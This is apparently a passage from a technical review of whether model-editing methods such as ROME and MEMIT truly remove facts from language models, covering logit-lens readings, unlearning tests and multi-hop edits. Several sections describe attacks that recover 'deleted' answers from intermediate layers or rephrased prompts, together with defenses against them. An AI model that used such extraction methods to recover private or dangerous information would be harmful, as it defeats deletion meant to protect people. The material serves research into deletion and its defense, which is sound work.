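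Testing a probe on subjects it was not trained on rules out the simplest form of memorisation. When words are given random tags, a probe can memorise the tags only for words in its training data and has to guess the rest. Likewise, a probe trained on half the subjects has no stored answers for the other half.

When researchers optimise a prompt on one set of facts and test it on another, the prompt can still learn regularities from the first set, such as which names tend to go with Italy. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised this problem and ran control experiments to separate what such a prompt learns from what it helps the model recall.

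### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

The logit lens has no trained parameters, so it cannot memorise answers, which is why Belinkov recommends parameter-free methods where they are available. But the lens skips the remaining layers, and Belrose and colleagues found that this distorts its readings in several ways.

Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the model can come to rely on it, but the lens leaves it out. Layers can also represent the same feature differently, which the paper calls representational drift, while the output matrix fits only the last layer's form. A few entries of the hidden state vary much more than the rest and are spread unevenly across layers, so they can also distort the reading.

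The size of these errors depends on the model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and found that they differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token.

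If the lens ranks "Paris" 5,000th at an early layer, that layer may therefore still encode it, and a rank of 5th may only reflect the lens's bias towards that word. Comparing "Paris" with "London" on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower doesn't correct for this bias, since the lens might favour "Paris" on every prompt. A better check is to rank both words on prompts about the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben, and see whether each city ranks higher for its own landmark than for the other one.

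The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias. It is also less likely than a probe to learn facts that the model lacks, because it isn't trained on true answers. To compare an edited model with the original, it seems best to train the lens on the unedited model and use it on both. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version. But a ROME edit can abruptly change a single hidden state, so the lens may not work as well after such an edit.

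### Readable at two tokens, used at one

A reading can pass all these checks even when the model doesn't use the information. Belinkov's review describes experiments in which researchers removed a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. Some properties that a probe could read very well mattered little for the model's predictions.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found a clear case of this in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, "Austin", depends on an intermediate answer, "Texas", which the prompt doesn't mention. They looked for "Texas" with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which first translates a hidden state using an average estimate of how changes at that layer affect the output.

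They tested 25 such questions about American cities, all of which the model answered correctly. The Jacobian lens typically had the right state among its top five words from layer 7 at the city token and from layer 23 at the last token. As a control, they looked for a state from another question. It never entered the top five at the city token, and at the last token it did so for at most 16% of the questions at any layer. Going by the readings alone, the model has "Texas" in both places.

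They then changed the hidden state h to exchange one state for another:

h′ = h − (h·d_o) d_o + s |h·d_o| d_n

Here d_o is the direction for "Texas", d_n is the direction for "California", and s is a strength, set to 4. The second term removes the "Texas" component, and the third adds a "California" component four times as large. If the model works out the capital from this component, it should now answer "Sacramento".

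At the city token, the swap produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. In a similar set of questions about countries, it succeeded in 98%. Random changes never worked. At the last token, the swap succeeded in at most 8% of pairs for states and 22% for countries. In the Dallas example, the last-token swap made the model answer "California", so it changed the output without changing which capital the model worked out.

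Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at the city token. This is probably right, but the swap tests only one direction in the hidden state, and the last token could hold "Texas" in another form that the model does use. When they replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with one from a question about Oakland, the answer did change from layer 25 on. The result also comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and a small set of questions.

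In an edited model, "Paris" at the last token could similarly be a by-product that no later layer uses. Removing "Paris" from the state and checking whether the answer changes can't test this, because the model already answers "Rome" and would still do so even if later layers do use "Paris". The researcher has to measure whether the removal lowers the score of "Paris" at the output, or weaken the signal for "Rome" and see whether "Paris" returns ahead of other cities.

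An intervention that makes "Paris" appear doesn't prove that the model was already using "Paris" at the point of intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing an MLP layer's activations along a chosen direction can work by activating a dormant pathway, a route through the model that has no effect in ordinary runs. Rank-one edits can succeed in the same way, even if the edited weight never held the fact. According to the paper, changes made directly to the residual stream are less likely to mislead in this way.

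### Facts that played no part in the fitting

Suppose a researcher trains a correction that makes edited models give their original answers again. Restoring the answers used in training is weak evidence that they remained in the model, because the training data contained them. If the correction also restores answers that were not in the training data, those answers must have come from somewhere else.

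Deeb and Roger built a test on this idea for unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a model. They split facts that the model was supposed to have lost into a set T of 628 and a set V of 157, then retrained the model on T and measured its accuracy on V. One of their datasets pairs 20th-century events with their years, since knowing the year of one event should not help anyone guess the year of another.

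The method requires that training on T does not raise accuracy on V in a model that never learned either set. To be more confident of this, Deeb and Roger also made a dataset of random names with random birth years, which they first taught to the model. For facts from ordinary pretraining, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method they tested, as long as the model kept its performance on other tasks.

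Their experiments did not use ROME or MEMIT, but their design can also be applied to edits. Holmov and colleagues follow the same logic when they ask whether one mask can reverse edits with quite different content. Researchers still need to check that the facts are independent, because many CounterFact records share an original answer. A method could learn to promote "Paris" in general and appear to restore facts with that answer that it was not trained on. This test therefore also needs the comparison with other answers of the same type.

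Retraining also changes the weights. A good result on V shows that the weights still held the answers, but it doesn't show that the model was computing and then overriding them before the retraining.

### Three standards for changed knowledge

The purpose of an edit determines whether a surviving original answer counts as a failure. Saying that an edit changed a model's knowledge can mean that the model answers differently, that it uses the new fact wherever it is relevant, or that nobody can get the old fact out of it.

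The usual scores for efficacy and generalisation measure whether the model's answer has changed. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, observe that in practice editing changes the output for a prompt, although researchers often describe the goal as keeping the model's knowledge consistent. *STEAM* (2025) notes that producing the new answer doesn't confirm that the model has integrated it with the rest of its knowledge.

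To test whether an edited model applies a new fact consistently, Hase and colleagues trained a small model of 83 million parameters on sentences about an artificial world where some facts make others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affects which job they are likely to have. A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the answers a rational agent would give after each edit. On edits that should also change a second fact about the subject, the edited model was right on the edited prompt in 100% of cases, but on the second fact in only 1%, down from 97% before the edit. Each edit was a rank-one change to the MLP output matrices, learned by fine-tuning rather than computed with ROME's formula. Larger models might do better.

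In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) tested a similar property, which they call belief depth. They checked whether a model applies a new fact to related questions, maintains it when challenged, and represents it like genuine knowledge, as measured by linear probes. Mechanistic editing failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, except with facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

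An edited fact doesn't always determine how a model should answer related questions. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, it could have been moved there or built there. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds, one of 12 open problems they list. They also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to edit, since it may instead imitate the different authors in its training data. So if an edit doesn't carry over to related questions, the method may be at fault, the model may have limited consistency, or it may be wrong to assume that the model has consistent beliefs at all.

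A looser definition makes it easier for an original answer to count as still present. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least one context, and as known only if the model recalls it under any phrasing of the question, including when the question is reversed. By these definitions, an edited model could encode both "Paris" and "Rome" without knowing either.

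A model that has been corrected should use the new fact wherever it is relevant. If a model gives 1949 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, a correction should make it answer 1948 and put the organisation's 50th anniversary in 1998. The old date may remain readable in a middle layer as long as it doesn't affect what the model writes, and a model may even need it to explain a mistake in an old document. CounterFact is a limited guide to corrections because its edits replace true answers with false ones. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

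Private data is deleted only if nobody can extract it from the model. A model that gives a false phone number on every prompt has not deleted the real one if an attacker can still extract it. Deletion also does not require the model to give the false number consistently. Deeb and Roger define complete removal as leaving no information about the answer in the weights after unlearning. If the true answer had been different, the final weights should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the answer.

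A single working attack is enough to show that the original answer remains, but no set of failed attacks can show that it is gone, because an untried one might still succeed. If the edit was meant to delete the answer, even reading the answer from a layer before the edit counts as evidence, provided the method beats guessing and was not fitted to the answer, because anyone with the weights can run the model up to that layer and read the hidden state there.

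## Deleted answers read from intermediate layers with the logit lens

ROME and MEMIT did poorly at deleting facts in one of the first direct tests. In 2023 Patil and colleagues edited language models with both methods, then applied the logit lens to the edited models' middle layers to look for the "deleted" answers. In their main experiment, which used ROME, 38% of these answers appeared in a list of 20 candidate tokens. The same kind of edit made with MEMIT left 89% of the answers in such a list on a second dataset.

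Patil and colleagues were concerned about private and dangerous information in language models. Developers usually stop a chatbot from revealing such information by training it to respond differently, but this may leave the information in the weights, available to anyone who has a copy. Patil and colleagues argued that editing the weights directly was a better way to delete it. Most of their experiments used GPT-J (2021), and the rest used GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 7B (2023).

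### Two ways to list candidates

In one example from the paper, a model originally completes the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "Spain", but no longer does so after an edit. When the edited model runs on the same prompt, the logit lens converts its hidden state at each layer ℓ in a chosen set L into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, D(ℓ).

Their head projection attack takes the k most probable tokens from each layer:

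C = ⋃ top-k(D(ℓ)), for all ℓ in L

The candidate list C contains at most B = k|L| tokens, where B is the attack budget. For GPT-J, the attack takes four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, so B = 20. In the paper's illustration, "Spain" is among the top four tokens in some middle layers, along with "Madrid" and "Catalonia", but has dropped out by the last layer.

The probability delta attack looks at changes between consecutive layers instead:

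C = ⋃ [top-k(D(ℓ+1) − D(ℓ)) ∪ bottom-k(D(ℓ+1) − D(ℓ))], for all ℓ in L

If "Spain" goes from 1% to 12% between two layers while "the" stays at 30%, only "Spain" goes on the list. The bottom-k term is meant to catch an answer when its probability falls again. It did not help with GPT-J, where the best version took only the two largest rises at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23).

Patil and colleagues chose k and the layers by trying several combinations on 100 separate facts and keeping the most successful one. They then measured the share of the N test facts whose original answer yᵢ was in the list Cᵢ:

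AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

The term in brackets is 1 if the answer is in the list and 0 otherwise. With GPT-J, N was 587 for CounterFact and 454 for zsRE, a dataset of short questions and answers derived from Wikipedia. Every answer was a single token to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 2% before the edit. Each edit deleted one fact.

The main experiment used ROME on CounterFact, with edits that made GPT-J answer with a meaningless word. Attack success reached 38% with 20 candidate answers (B = 20) and hardly rose with longer lists. With only one candidate, the probability delta attack still found the answer 18% of the time. This result is in one way more convincing, because a single candidate can't cover every country or continent. Interpreting it still requires knowing how often a fixed guess, such as the most common answer in the dataset, would have been right.

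### Three goals for a deletion

Deleting a fact doesn't require any particular new answer, so the researchers had to decide what the edit should optimise. They compared three existing objectives:

- The "empty response" objective, which the main experiment used, raises the probability of the word "dummy".
- "Fact erasure" lowers the probability of the original answer.
- "Error injection" raises the probability of a false answer from the dataset, as an ordinary CounterFact edit does.

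The head projection attack on GPT-J, with a budget of 20, had these success rates in per cent:

| Objective of the edit | CounterFact, ROME | CounterFact, MEMIT | zsRE, ROME | zsRE, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "dummy" | 37 | 67 | 37 | 89 |
| Lower the original answer | 22 | 39 | 41 | 43 |
| Raise a false answer | 99 | 99 | 21 | 90 |

All the edits had worked well at the output. Patil and colleagues measured this with a Rewrite Score, the change in the target's probability as a share of the largest possible change. The score was between 86% and nearly 100% for every combination in the table.

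Lowering the original answer hid it best in three of the four columns, which makes sense because neither of the other objectives contains a term for it. The choice of string also matters, since using "I don't know" instead of "dummy" with ROME on CounterFact raised success from 37% to 55%.

False-answer edits most closely resemble ordinary knowledge editing, and on CounterFact they left almost every original answer among the candidates. The attack also worked on the other models after ROME edits, succeeding on 99.7% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 65% in Llama 2. The Llama 2 edits were weaker, however, with a Rewrite Score of 75%.

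The 21% for ROME on zsRE doesn't fit this pattern. The final version of Patil and colleagues' paper, published at ICLR in 2024, has the same figures as the first and doesn't explain this exception. The dataset alone can't be responsible, because MEMIT's false-answer edits on zsRE left 90% of the answers readable. ROME's edits were also about equally strong on both datasets, with Rewrite Scores of 99.4% on zsRE and 99.3% on CounterFact. The probability delta attack narrows the gap between the datasets but doesn't close it, with 45% on zsRE and 99.8% on CounterFact.

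The exact figures are also slightly inconsistent with the sample sizes. No whole number of facts out of 587 gives 99.20%, and none out of 454 gives 20.68%. The researchers may have used slightly different samples for some of the results, but that would not account for the gap of nearly 80 points, which remains unexplained.

MEMIT usually left more answers readable than ROME. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make the answer easier to extract, or that MEMIT's edits may have been weaker. Their GPT-2 XL results count somewhat against the second explanation. With the "dummy" objective, MEMIT had a slightly higher Rewrite Score than ROME (99.95% against 99.73%), yet the head projection attack succeeded on 87% of facts after MEMIT and 28% after ROME. But scores this close to 100% are weak evidence of how strongly the two edits changed the middle layers.

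### The missing comparisons

All the layers in these lists come after the edited weights. In GPT-J, the researchers edited layer 6 with ROME and layers 5 to 7 with MEMIT, and they read from layer 8 onwards. *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses*, the documentation of Patil, Hase and Bansal's code (2023), gives the edited layer as 17 for GPT-2 XL and 7 for Llama 2, and the attacks on those models start at layers 36 and 21. The results therefore can't come from hidden states before the edited layers, which the edit couldn't change.

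However, the paper doesn't report a chance rate or how often a wrong answer of the same type appeared in the lists. It also has no explicit baseline for the unedited model, but one additional experiment comes close. The researchers fine-tuned the MLP matrix that ROME edits while tightly limiting how far the weights could move. In one version, the Rewrite Score was 0.00 and accuracy on other facts did not change, so the model was in effect still the original GPT-J. The head projection attack found the answer in 99.3% of cases for this version.

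This is a rough baseline. Another row of the same table repeats four values from the Llama 2 results, apparently through a copying error. But a figure near 99% is plausible for an unedited model that knows all the facts, and it changes how the other results should be interpreted.

On CounterFact, false-answer edits with ROME left the attack's success rate at about 99%, the same as before any edit. The "dummy" edits lowered it to 37%, so for most facts they pushed the original answer out of the top tokens in layers 17 to 21. The 38% in the paper's abstract is high for someone who wants private data deleted, but it is also evidence that a ROME edit can change the middle layers a great deal.

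The difference between the two objectives may depend on the type of answer. After an edit from "Spain" to "Italy", the model still has to name a country and may keep promoting several, including "Spain". After an edit to "dummy", it no longer has to name a country, so it need not promote any. Some of the 99% may therefore reflect the type of answer rather than a surviving fact about the university. The type of answer probably doesn't explain all of it, because the lists are short, neighbouring layers often repeat tokens, and many CounterFact prompts ask for something like a city, which has far more possible answers than the list has entries.

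Without counts for other countries, such as "France" or "Portugal", the result could mean either that the edit suppressed the original answer or that little more than the answer's category survived.

### Objectives that act on intermediate layers

Patil and colleagues also tried to make edits that hide the answer from the lens. The search for the new value v* can optimise any quantity calculated from the model's hidden states, so they included the lens's distributions in the objective. For GPT-J, they did this at layers 8 and 9 and from layer 16 to the end, which covers every layer the attacks read. According to the code's documentation, they combined these objectives with fact erasure.

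The head projection defense minimises

(1/|L|) Σ max(0, D_answer(ℓ) − D_k(ℓ) + m), summed over ℓ in L

Here D_answer(ℓ) is the original answer's probability at layer ℓ, D_k(ℓ) is the k-th highest probability at that layer, and m is a margin. A layer contributes nothing once the answer's probability is at least m below the k-th highest. With ROME on CounterFact, this cut the head projection attack's success rate to 4%. The probability delta attack still succeeded 20% of the time on the same edited models, because an answer can stay out of the top four at every layer and still be among the tokens whose probabilities rise fastest.

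The max-entropy defense doesn't mention the original answer. It maximises the average entropy of the lens's distributions:

−(1/|L|) Σ_ℓ Σ_y D_y(ℓ) log D_y(ℓ)

Entropy is highest when all tokens y have the same probability, so the objective pushes the middle layers towards giving the lens no information about the next token. On CounterFact it had these results, in per cent, with a budget of 20:

| Model and method | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack |
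|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 34.2 | 39.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 6.3 | 41.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 21.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The paper's headline claim that the defense lowers attack success from 38% to 2.4% comes from the first row. ROME on zsRE gave similar figures, 2.9% and 2.4%. The side effects were moderate. On GPT-J, accuracy on neighbouring prompts changed by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for "dummy" edits and 8.7 for fact erasure alone.

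But the effect depends heavily on the method and the model. With MEMIT on GPT-J, more than a third of the answers remained readable. In GPT-2 XL, the probability delta attack succeeded more often after max-entropy edits with ROME (41%) than after simple "dummy" edits (34%).

The max-entropy objective doesn't require the edit to remove the answer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives each token a probability of 0.002%. If "Spain" had 0.004% and the other tokens shared the rest equally, the entropy would be almost at its maximum, but "Spain" would still rank first. In GPT-J, the original answer's rank evidently fell too, since the attack depends on ranks. But the objective only constrains the result of applying one matrix, W_U, to the hidden state. The state may still encode "Spain" in a direction that barely affects that result, where a trained probe or another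 lens could find it.

Different lenses can give very different readings of the same hidden states. When Zahedi and colleagues asked a model about American cities, they could read the intermediate answer with the logit lens only from layer 22, 15 layers later than with the Jacobian lens. Someone relying on the logit lens would have missed the answer in the layers between, although the model was using it at the city token. The model was unedited, so this doesn't show that max-entropy edits hide answers in the same way.

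The head projection defense could even reveal the deleted answer. If the middle layers still promote six continents but not "Africa", an attacker who suspects an edit can guess that it removed "Africa". Patil and colleagues did not test attacks that look for a conspicuously missing answer.

### The same fact in different words

In a third attack, which doesn't use hidden states, Patil and colleagues had another language model rephrase the prompt, selected four versions, and sampled five answers to each from the edited model. This again gave 20 candidates.

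With ROME on CounterFact, the rephrasing attack succeeded 29% of the time after "dummy" edits and 28% after max-entropy edits, although the max-entropy objective had reduced the readings on the original prompt to about 2%. With MEMIT, rephrasing succeeded 51% of the time after max-entropy edits.

The baseline for these percentages is 76%, the same attack's success rate on the fine-tuned GPT-J whose behaviour had not changed. ROME edits therefore carried over to many rephrased questions, but not all.

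To make the rephrased prompts, the researchers paraphrased the whole sentence, including the true answer, kept only versions that still ended with that answer, and then removed it. An attacker who doesn't know the answer could not select prompts this way, and might do worse.

Rephrasing the prompt tests whether the edited weights can still produce the original answer, not whether the answer appears in intermediate layers on the original prompt. A new wording can change the key at the last subject token, so the edited matrix may return less of the new value. It can also draw on other parts of the model. If the model then answers "Spain", the weights can still produce that answer, but this doesn't show that the model computes "Spain" on the original prompt and overrides it. The max-entropy results show that the lens can reveal almost nothing on the original prompt while the weights still contain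 many of the answers.

Adding rephrased prompts to the editing objective also failed unless the attacker used exactly the same wording. More aggressive edits lowered the attack's success rate but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

### Later uses of the lens on edited models

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, reads hidden states with the logit lens and also changes them to test whether the model uses the information found there. Patil and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results don't show whether "Spain" in layers 17 to 21 still affects the output. The missing test matters for the claim that edits suppress facts, but not for whether the fact was deleted.

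Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on language models released in 2025 or 2026. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack-and-defense approach to models that process images as well as text. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) recovered answers from edited and unlearned models by splitting prompts into different tokens. The original answer was among five candidates 74.5% of the time, but this attack manipulates the input and does not use the logit lens.

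More recent papers have applied the logit lens to edited models to track the new answer rather than the original one. In *STEAM*, the probability of an edited answer rises sharply from the middle layers, whereas that of an answer learned in training rises gradually. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) edits facts that serve as intermediate steps in longer questions. At the final layer, the median rank of the new intermediate answer improved from 1,072 before the edit to 34 after it. These readings show the new answer gaining support, but determining whether the original answer lost support would require its rank in the same hidden states.

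## Copies of the fact in layers the edit did not change

If a model holds the same fact in more than one layer, the original answer could survive an edit without any suppression. One sign of such copies is that the layers that seem to hold a fact in GPT-J do not match the layers where an edit to that fact works.

### Where an edit works and where the fact is

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at individual facts instead. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, added noise to each subject, and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For each group of layers they calculated how much of the lost probability came back:

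tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In one example, the noise lowers the probability the model assigns to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 92.3% to 0.1%. If a restoration brought it back to 46.2%, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

The effect peaked in different layers for different facts. With layers counted from 1, ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

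The researchers then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers. The edits were no more successful in the layers where tracing found the fact, although they should have been if an edit works by replacing the stored fact. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

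These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME rarely failed. Its average Rewrite Score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and edits with other goals, including one that only lowered the probability of the original answer, where one would expect the fact's location to matter most. Across all these variants, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

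One proposed explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. Causal tracing measures where the model carries information about the answer during a run, while edit success measures where changing the weights can alter the output. ROME can therefore edit a fact successfully at layer 6 even if its tracing effect peaks at layer 18, and this success doesn't show that layer 6 held the fact.

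Hase and colleagues did not test the override hypothesis, and their tracing results come from the unedited model. A later layer that helped to produce "Paris" before an edit may help to produce "Rome" afterward, when it receives a different value from layer 6. The tracing peaks outside the edited range show where other copies of the fact might be, but testing whether those copies survive requires a prompt that draws on them after the edit.

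### A question that never mentions Spain

Suppose a model is edited to replace Madrid with Hartford as the capital of Spain, and it now completes "The capital city of Spain is" with "Hartford". The prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" takes two steps, from Barcelona to Spain and from Spain to its capital, and the edited fact is the second step. If the edit had fully replaced the old fact, the model would complete this prompt with "Hartford" too, but edited models often produce "Madrid".

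Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, attribute this to copies of the fact in deeper MLP layers. They began with the unedited GPT-J and questions that it could answer without examples. At the last token of each prompt, they used the logit lens to get the probability p of a word at every layer, then rescaled it:

Info(layer) = (p_layer − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

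On two-step questions, the intermediate answer (here "Spain") peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer ("Madrid") in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the country directly, the country had no such peak at the last token. The rescaling sets each word's highest probability to 1, however small it was, so the curves show in which layers "Spain" is most readable but not how strongly the model encodes it.

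To test whether the model used "Spain", Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last token. They looked for the smallest change that would lower the logit-lens score of "Spain" to the minimum in the vocabulary, and added a correction that kept the probability of "Madrid" at that layer unchanged. Any fall in the probability of "Madrid" at later layers should then come from the loss of "Spain". The probability of the final answer fell when they made this change in layers 17 to 19. Suppressing a randomly chosen unrelated word in the same way had no significant effect. A different country would have been a stricter control, since its direction is probably more similar to that of "Spain".

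The evidence that the MLP blocks do the second lookup is weaker. Zhang and colleagues removed "Spain" from an MLP block's output and found that "Madrid" became less probable, mainly in layers 17 to 21. But by their description, they read "Madrid" from the same output they had just changed. Nothing is computed between the change and the reading, so the result could just mean that the vectors for the two words overlap. A test of retrieval would have to change the block's input. A caption in their appendix mentions the MLP input, so they may have done this.

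*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* also suggests that deeper layers play a role, using another method that estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to an answer. For 100 two-step questions in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, MLP blocks mattered most in layers 0 to 10, with a second cluster around layers 17 to 22.

In Zahedi and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, however, exchanging one intermediate state for another at the last token rarely changed which capital the model worked out. The second lookup could therefore take place at "Barcelona" instead. But GPT-J may work differently from Gemma, or removing an intermediate answer may do damage that exchanging it does not. At either token, the lookup would use layers or keys that an edit to "Spain" doesn't target.

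### Editing the deeper layers as well

Zhang and colleagues then edited GPT-J with PMET, a locate-then-edit method that computes weight changes the same way as MEMIT. They edited layers 3 to 8, counting from 0, which are the six layers MEMIT usually edits. On one set of two-step questions, the edited model gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time when the edited fact was the first step, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", but only 2.9% of the time when it was the second step, as in the Barcelona question.

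Low accuracy alone doesn't reveal which answer the model gave instead. For the larger MQuAKE-3K dataset, which has questions of two to four steps, they also counted how often the original answer appeared. The figures in per cent are:

| GPT-J | Edit in the first steps: new answer | Original answer | Edit in the last steps: new answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.0 | 38.4 | 7.0 | 44.3 |
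| PMET, layers 3–8 | 12.1 | 23.6 | 6.5 | 41.9 |
| PMET, layers 3–8 and 16–20 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 33.4 | 24.3 |

When the edited fact came last, the ordinary edit only reduced how often the model gave the original answer from 44.3% of cases to 41.9%. When asked to reason step by step, the edited model gave the original answer in 43.2% of cases. These are the edited model's outputs, so they are more direct evidence that the original knowledge survived than a reading from a middle layer.

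This result is unsurprising given how such edits work. The update ties "Hartford" to the key at the last subject token, "Spain", and the Barcelona question doesn't contain that word. At "Barcelona", the edited layers receive a different key and should return nearly the same values as before. Under the logit lens, "Spain" is most readable at the last token only in layers 15 to 17, well after the edited layers. "Hartford" probably never enters the residual stream strongly enough to suppress "Madrid".

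On the direct prompt, a copy in the deeper layers may have little influence on whether the model answers "Hartford" or "Madrid". Zhang and colleagues found that removing "Spain" from the last token hardly affected the answer when the prompt named Spain, which suggests that the deeper lookup is mostly inactive on such prompts. Patil and colleagues did read original answers from layers 17 to 21 of GPT-J on direct prompts, but this lookup doesn't readily explain those readings.

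Zhang and colleagues added a second edit to reach the deeper layers and called the combined method IFMET. They searched Wikidata for facts that lead to the edited subject, such as that a city is in Spain, and used them to build two-step prompts. They then optimised for "Hartford" as the answer at the last token of these prompts and changed the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 20. For questions that use the edited fact in the last steps, the second edit raised the share of new answers from 6.5% to 33.4% and lowered the share of original answers from 41.9% to 24.3%.

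They also tested the method with some parts changed or left out, using a smaller set of questions. Efficacy here is the usual score on the direct prompt.

| Edit of GPT-J | Multi-step accuracy (%) | Efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers only (PMET) | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| Early layers, then deeper layers with two-step prompts | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| Deeper layers only, with two-step prompts | 23.1 | 66.6 |
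| Early layers, then deeper layers with direct prompts | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Early layers twice, the second time with two-step prompts | 15.1 | 99.6 |

The gain required both the deeper layers and the two-step prompts. In the third row, after an edit to the deeper layers alone, the model answered more multi-step questions correctly than after the ordinary edit, but it still ranked the original answer above the new one on a third of the direct prompts. Multi-step questions and direct prompts seem to depend on partly different weights. The same comparison in Llama 2 7B gave a similar pattern.

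But the improvement doesn't prove that layers 16 to 20 contained "Madrid". Hase and colleagues had shown that an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact, so the second edit may have added a strong "Hartford" signal that overrides a "Madrid" signal coming from somewhere else. The edit also optimised the model's answers to prompts that closely resemble the test questions, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe excluding the test questions' own first facts from those prompts. Any such overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because prompts that Llama 2 generated itself worked nearly as well in that model (26.9% against 28.4%).

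The wider edit also reduced the share of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged in GPT-J, from 78.6% to 69.9%. The original answer still appeared in about a quarter of the questions whose last steps involved the edited fact, more than half as often as before any edit. The model may hold further copies of the fact, or the second edit may not have carried over to some of the questions.

### How the new answer rises through the layers

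*STEAM* reports logit-lens readings in which an edited answer rises more abruptly through the layers than the same answer does for a fact the model had learned. If the edited answer is "Hartford", for example, the learned fact could be that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut.

The abrupt rise is to be expected if the edit inserts a vector optimised to produce one word. It suggests that the model doesn't arrive at "Hartford" the way it arrives at learned answers. The curve for "Hartford" would look much the same whether "Madrid" had disappeared from the same layers or still ranked second in all of them.

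A second measurement in *STEAM* is slightly more relevant to the original answer. For each new answer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of up to 64 known facts that share it, then measured how similar the edited prompt's hidden state was to this average. In GPT-J, the similarity was necessarily identical in the edited and unedited models up to the edited layer. After that layer, the edited model's similarity curve kept roughly the same shape as the unedited model's but gradually declined, so the edit did not bring the state closer to how the model normally represents the new answer.

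The edited state did not necessarily stay close to "Madrid", because two vectors can be equally similar to a third without being similar to each other. To test this, the researchers would have needed to compare the edited state with the average for facts whose answer is "Madrid".

The lens readings in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* concern edits to the first step of a question. In the Barcelona example, such an edit might move Barcelona to Portugal, making "Portugal" the new intermediate answer and "Lisbon" the correct final one. The researchers used their own method, MCircKE, rather than ROME or MEMIT, for the edits that raised the new intermediate answer to a median rank of 34. MCircKE first estimates which components the model uses to answer a multi-step question, then trains small additions to those components' weights in both attention and MLP blocks.

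The paper doesn't report where "Spain" ranked after the edit. If "Spain" fell from 20th to 2,000th, the edit removed most of the readable trace of the original intermediate answer. If it stayed at 20th, it would still outrank "Portugal".

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, compared edited and unedited GPT-2 models by removing connections one at a time to find those whose removal made the answer less likely. In one example, the new answer was "Intel". After a ROME edit, an attention head in layer 15 switched from passing on the word "controller" to passing on "Intel". After fine-tuning of layer 0, that layer's MLP block gave "Intel" a score above 10 and immediately made it the top word.

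Both edited models also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may add signals to the model without changing what it has stored. Their example is consistent with this, since a signal strong enough to affect other subjects might well override a stored fact. But they tracked "Intel" through the layers and not the answer it was meant to replace, so the example doesn't show that the stored fact was unchanged.

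### When a wrong answer is evidence of the old one

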